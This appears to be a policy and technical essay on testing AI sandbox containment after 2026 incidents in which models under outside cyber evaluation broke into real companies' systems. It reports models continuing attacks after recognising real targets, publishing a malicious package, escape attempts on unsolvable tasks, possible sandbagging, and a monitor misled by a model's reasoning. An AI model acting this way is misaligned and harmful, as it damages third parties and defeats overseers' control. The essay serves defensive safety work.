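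A result can go out of date even if the environment hasn't changed. Once a kernel flaw is published, later models can draw on the description, so a test from the month before is weak evidence about what they can do.

Flaws that nobody has found are harder to deal with. If no current tester can find a flaw in the package service, no attempt will reveal it until a model arrives that can. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a statistical approach to previously unseen kinds of failure. The approach updates an upper bound on the chance of meeting such a failure as test results come in, and testing stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold.

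Without test data or further assumptions, that bound can only be 1, because there could always be very many unseen failures, each rare. In the simplest case, the method also assumes the test inputs are independent draws from one distribution. A model that has learned to exploit a new kind of flaw breaks this assumption, so the method suits ordinary software failures better than escapes.

It is better to give testers control of the layer that might contain the flaw. If they start with full control of the package service and still can't reach the internet, the result covers every flaw in that service, including undiscovered ones, because no flaw could give an agent more than full control. The firewall behind the service may still have unknown flaws, so any layer whose failure would be serious needs another barrier behind it.

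Anthropic admitted in August that it had been relying largely on one layer of security, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. If a test of that layer finds no flaws but has missed one, there may be no other layer to stop an escape.

### A model that refuses or holds back

The team can easily see a refusal in the transcript and drop that attempt from the count. A model that appears to try but doesn't do its best is harder to recognise.

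Aonzo and colleagues compare this problem with one that malware analysts have faced for decades. Analysts run a suspicious program in an isolated environment to see what it does, but some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects analysis and does its damage only on a real victim's machine. The analyst's record is then accurate but useless for predicting what the program will do elsewhere.

The paper predicts that similar behaviour will become plausible in AI agents that work over many steps, can examine their surroundings, and benefit from appearing safe. Evaluated models meet the first two conditions by design. Whether they meet the third depends on their training and is hard for developers to check. The paper cites controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on particular tests, and others in which harmful behaviour stayed hidden until a trigger appeared.

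The comparison with malware analysis has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Developers build agents to be useful, not to cause harm as malware does. In an escape test, the red team also tells the model to break out, so the model doesn't have to guess that it is being tested. The main worry is therefore that it will hide its ability.

None of the 2026 incidents shows a model doing this in an escape test. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in the four incidents it investigated, but it found that Claude Mythos 5's answers depended somewhat on who seemed to be reading them. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't see, and in 13% otherwise.

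A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, unlike malware, which hides its harmful behaviour when it detects one. In Anthropic's simulations of a hacking task with no permitted solution, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. A tester therefore can't correct a result for test recognition without knowing whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

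A model's disposition to escape matters even more when nobody has asked it to. Anthropic also gave eight models simulated tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. The share of runs with an attempted escape ranged from 0% for Mythos 5.1 to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a developer sees no escapes in 10,000 ordinary runs, the agent may not have tried to escape in most of them, so the developer can't count them all as tests of the sandbox.

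Planted weaknesses expose a model that holds back on everything, because it will fail to report those too. They may not expose a model that recognises them, reports them and hides a real one, so they should look as much like ordinary mistakes as possible. Using testers from different developers also helps, since they are less likely to hold back in the same places. Aonzo and colleagues advise running the same task under several versions of the test conditions, reporting the worst result instead of the average, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after deployment. Reporting the worst result seems right for containment, because one escape is enough to cause harm.

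### Trusting a model to test its own sandbox

Anthropic asks its partners to have the evaluated model attack the sandbox that will hold it. This looks circular, because if the model can't be trusted to stay inside, its report that there is no way out may not be trustworthy either.

Evaluators shouldn't trust the model's word, and the procedure doesn't require them to. When the model reports a flaw, an engineer or another model can repeat the attack on a fresh copy of the environment and see whether it retrieves the secret from the host. A report of no flaws can't be checked this way. Others can check how many tokens the model used and which services it attacked, but not whether it left out something it had noticed.

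Kaur gives a formula for the same asymmetry in the related question of whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. If a test has a false-alarm rate of ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has this capability by a factor of 1/ε, which is 1,000 when the rate is one in a thousand. When the harmful output is rare, a clean result leaves those odds almost unchanged.

Evaluators should therefore use the model's findings but give it no say in whether the environment passes. A dishonest model can withhold a flaw, but this does little damage unless people take its silence to mean the environment is secure. It could also suggest a repair that creates a new vulnerability, so someone else should write and test the fix.

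The circularity can return during review, because models also read the transcripts. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reviewers of an escape test should therefore read the commands and their results at least once without the model's reasoning.

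A search for past escapes has the same weakness as a failed escape attempt. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. Its AI-assisted search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no further case as severe. The wider search gives much better evidence than the first, but a Claude model was again judging the conduct of Claude models.

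CAISI combines the verdicts of several independent reviewer models, has people validate the results, and warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. It also recommends sharing transcripts so others can look for what the evaluator overlooked. Transcripts of escape tests are too dangerous to publish until the flaws they reveal are fixed, but a developer can show them to an outside reviewer in confidence.

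A developer can safely publish the number of complete escape attempts, the tokens allowed for each, the date of the configuration and the share of planted weaknesses that the tester found. Readers could then judge how much evidence a test with no escapes provides. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact count of harmful cases and the exact number of trials.

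## Environments run by outside evaluators

A developer that runs its own tests can look up how it configured the sandbox. When another company runs the sandbox, the developer relies on that company's description of it, and the company relies on the developer to explain what the test requires. Each may assume the other has checked the sandbox's boundary.

Anthropic uses outside partners because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone and provide an independent assessment. But these partners often work with pre-release models whose cyber safeguards the developer has reduced, so one wrong network setting can give a capable hacking agent access to the open internet. This happened in 2026 to four developers that used the same company.

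### Six runs at Irregular

Irregular is an Israeli security company that builds simulated networks and tests AI models in them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing its cyber evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out. It checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model working in Irregular's environment broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

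In each run, the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and capture a flag. Anthropic told it in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The environment was in fact connected to the internet, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the six runs. In these runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in through basic weaknesses. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Twice it reasoned that the real company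 must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that its internet access was simulated, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026.

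The third model, an internal research model, also could not reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the compromised machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic was at first encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. But when it later replayed the research model's run from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. Anthropic also showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its own run piece by piece, without the context. The model judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems, but during the run it had clearly labelled the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now regrets claiming so firmly that its models believed they were in a simulation. Whatever the models believed,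 a tester can't rely on a model to notice that the environment is misconfigured and stop.

The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into outside systems.

### The check that would have exposed the fault

None of these models had to break out of a sandbox. Before the first run, someone could have checked the environment's isolation in minutes, without an AI model, by sending a request from inside it to an outside server they controlled. If the request arrives, the environment is not isolated.

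That test would probably have been enough in the Opus 4.7 case, because the container had a direct connection. It might have missed the problem in the Mythos 5 case, where the model reached the internet about 30 actions into its run, using credentials it found inside the task. A request from the agent's starting point might have failed, and everybody would have concluded that the sandbox was sealed. The tester therefore has to repeat the request from every machine and with every credential in the exercise. An engineer who works through the reference solution will visit most of those places anyway.

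Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for a connection test. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including any of the six. A connection test exposes the fault before the first run because the connection is open whether or not an agent uses it.

An elaborate adversarial test can also miss an open connection. A red team that concentrates on the kernel may never try an ordinary web request, or may use the connection without reporting it because the team didn't have to break anything to get the request out. Every escape test should therefore begin with the plain connection test, and the team should record an open connection as a containment failure even though using it takes no skill.

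### Irregular's account and the other developers

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's production database. Irregular says it normally checks that a fictional company name does not match a real company or website, but it missed a little-known domain. Because internet access was on, several developers' models mistook the real site for the target. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

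OpenAI heard from Irregular on July 29, two days after Anthropic notified the company. In its August 4 disclosure, OpenAI describes the same pattern. Its models had been told they had no internet access, and one of them exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. That model also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular has not identified any impact beyond the site's data.

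Meta and Google also had incidents, but fewer details are public. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in its case. As of August 7, Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Google disclosed its case about a month after the others, and its models reportedly stopped once they identified the website as real, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*.

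Irregular describes a single scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Switching off one scenario is a sufficient repair only if the fault was confined to it. If Anthropic is right, the open connection probably came from something that several scenarios shared. Irregular has published few technical details, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct.

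Irregular and Anthropic also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the model received the target's name and its internal addresses. Anthropic says none of the prompts defined which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. Both statements can be true, since a model can be given addresses to start from without being forbidden to go elsewhere.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure at a technology event in London. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* quotes him as saying that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended" and that the fix was straightforward. The time pressure is plausible, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. It also uses different settings in different experiments, and argues that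 some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. An evaluator that offers both connected and isolated tests has to agree on the setting with its customer each time, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting it.

### What Anthropic asks of its partners

Anthropic requires outside cyber evaluators of its pre-release models to commit to the practices it published in August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The evaluators must have the model probe its sandbox and must address four problems that appeared in the Irregular runs.

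To keep the environment isolated, Anthropic's published rule requires someone to verify the network configuration before every evaluation, so that neither party assumes the other has already checked. Repeating the check also catches changes made since the last evaluation. However, Anthropic does not specify who should do it, so each party could still assume the other has.

**Solvable tasks.** Partners have to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because an agent that cannot complete its task as intended often looks for another way. Five of the six runs went wrong after the model had trouble reaching its simulated target. The target can be down even when the challenge is solvable, so the evaluator also needs to check that it responds when each run starts. The Opus 4.6 incident suggests also giving the agent a working way to end the task and report a problem, a precaution missing from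 Anthropic's published list.

Partners should write the scope in the prompt as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a statement of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat whatever it reaches as simulated. Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries.

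Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. These replays began in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, so stating the scope clearly at the start may work better. But a rule that appears only once may have less effect after hundreds of turns, so evaluators could have the harness repeat it.

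A monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves its scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Irregular points out that most existing tools also flag legitimate attacks, so the evaluator has to give the monitor the scope. The scope should include addresses, because in the Opus 4.7 case a monitor given only the target's name could have mistaken the real company for the fictional one.

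A live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between choosing its plan and publishing the package. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, although it developed them afterwards.

### Who should test, and who should see the results

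The evaluator is best placed to check its own environment because it has access and knows every machine. But it also has a deadline and a waiting customer, and customers may not punish it for a mistake. Before Google's disclosure, Irregular's chief technology officer told Globes that the company had lost no clients over the incidents and that its client relationships had grown stronger.

A developer has reason to inspect an outside evaluator's environment because it bears much of the blame if its model attacks a third party. It also often has stronger models to test the environment with. But the evaluator may not want to give a customer access to systems that also hold other customers' work, and if five developers use the same evaluator, their inspections would mostly repeat one another.

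The developer and the evaluator can share the work of the connection test without relying on each other's word. The developer runs a server on the public internet, and the evaluator's software tries to contact it from inside the environment before each run. If the server records a request, the run doesn't start. If it records nothing, the environment could be isolated, or nobody may have run the test, so the evaluator should log each attempt and occasionally send one from a machine with internet access to confirm that the server records it.

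An independent body can examine things that both companies have an interest in ignoring. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. The arrangement proved useful before the investigation was complete. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first search had missed.

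Investigations of this kind come after the damage, but evaluators can also undergo routine audits beforehand. For METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an outside auditor examined the design of the security controls on METR's evaluation platform as of August 1, 2025. A Type 1 audit covers how controls are designed on a given date, not how they work over the following months. An evaluator could pass the audit and then leave a connection open in one scenario, so the audit complements the test before each run but can't replace it.

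The developer and the evaluator should both see the full results of every boundary test, and an independent reviewer should be able to see them on request. Other customers don't need the details of a weakness, but they need to know quickly if an environment they used had one. OpenAI depended on such warnings twice that summer, once from Irregular and once from AISI, which told OpenAI on August 3 about the unsanctioned activity in AISI's own tests.

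### Records that survive a mistake

When an evaluator discovers a fault, each customer wants to know whether the fault affected its runs. A commentary in SC Media argues that customers should settle in advance how they will find out. It recommends a dated record of every run, covering the software version, the network access actually in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, any services shared with other customers, and the location of the evidence.

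| Record for each run | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Version of the environment and harness | Did this run use the faulty setup? |
| Result of the connection test | Could the agent reach the internet? |
| Targets, and the date of the last name check | Did a fictional name match a real organisation? |
| Model and safeguard settings | What was the agent able to do? |
| Services shared with other customers | Whom else does the evaluator have to warn? |
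| Location of transcripts and network logs | What evidence is left? |

The table records a test result where many evaluators would record the intended configuration. Both companies thought the Irregular environment was isolated, so a record of its intended configuration would have listed the affected runs as safe.

A check that a domain name is unregistered also needs a date, because a name that was free when the evaluator designed a scenario may belong to a real company by the time of the run. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run. Evaluators could also use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards keep out of public registration, but a model would then more easily recognise that it was being tested.

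Without such records, Anthropic at first missed some of the affected runs when it searched for them. If it had stored a test result for each run, it could have found most of the exposed runs with one query and reviewed transcripts only to find out what the agents had done with the connection.

### Contract terms and regulation

The SC Media commentary proposes two contract terms to go with the records. The first would require the evaluator to notify a customer of any serious fault in a setup that the customer's runs had used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The second would let the customer require the evaluator to check which past runs used the faulty configuration. Ordinary security testing contracts usually require notice only if something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement.

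Both terms seem like a small burden compared with the alternative, at least for an evaluator that keeps the records. They would matter most to smaller customers, who lack Anthropic's staff and leverage. The evaluator would have to define a serious fault narrowly, because customers who receive a notice for every minor bug will stop reading the notices.

Anthropic's partner practices are the clearest example so far of a developer making containment a condition of access. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices. Its earlier guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), was published in May, two months before the incidents became public, and focused on designing valid evaluations.

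No law or regulation appears to require anyone to test the containment of an outside evaluator's environment. NAAIMES (2026), the July guidance from the international network of government AI institutes, sets out best practices for choosing, designing and running third-party evaluations, but nobody has to follow them. Irregular has promised a white paper on secure cyber evaluations, but following it would also be voluntary.

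An older paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), recommends that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit outside evaluators. Accreditation could make the connection test and the run records compulsory, and developers would not each have to inspect an evaluator separately. But AISI had its own incident in July, so the accrediting body would need outside scrutiny too. AISI said in October that the NCSC had helped it rebuild its controls.

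Liability is also unsettled. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer when Martin asked whether any affected organisation was considering legal action or whether law enforcement had contacted them. If a court has to divide the blame for a case like this, a written agreement on who checks the boundary will probably matter a great deal.

### Access for evaluators

Stricter conditions make outside evaluation harder, and many researchers already thought that evaluators had too little access. Tlaie and Farrell object that most outside tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, and they compare this to asking a machine whether it is safe. They want evaluators to examine the model's internal workings as well. Their security concerns are mainly about protecting the model, for instance from theft during a remote evaluation. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, ran workshops with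 evaluators, developers and security specialists and produced a matrix relating types of access to their risks.

Since the incidents of 2026, evaluators have also had to protect the rest of the world from the model, and an organisation that can keep a developer's secrets may still be unable to contain an agent. Some measures, such as blocking outgoing traffic, help with both tasks. However, reduced safeguards increase the risk to the outside world even if the evaluator never has access to the model's weights.

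A developer could respond by sharing less. ITPro carried a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Withholding a model prevents an incident at the evaluator, but the public must then rely on the developer's claims about it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example of such reliance. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert work, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration.

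Outside evaluations could also run on the developer's infrastructure. The evaluator would write and score the tasks, and the developer would be solely responsible for the boundary. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation in 2025 but thought it was not yet feasible. Anthropic has since taken a small step in this direction by agreeing to host embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, who will monitor its development practices.

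Having the developer host the evaluation would have removed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. But the developer could see the tasks and might influence the test conditions. Its environment may also be no safer than the evaluator's, since the worst escape of 2026 happened inside OpenAI. Developer hosting makes most sense for small evaluators that lack the staff to contain a frontier model. Evaluators that can pass the boundary tests should keep their own environments, because a developer is likely to overlook the same weaknesses in every test it hosts.
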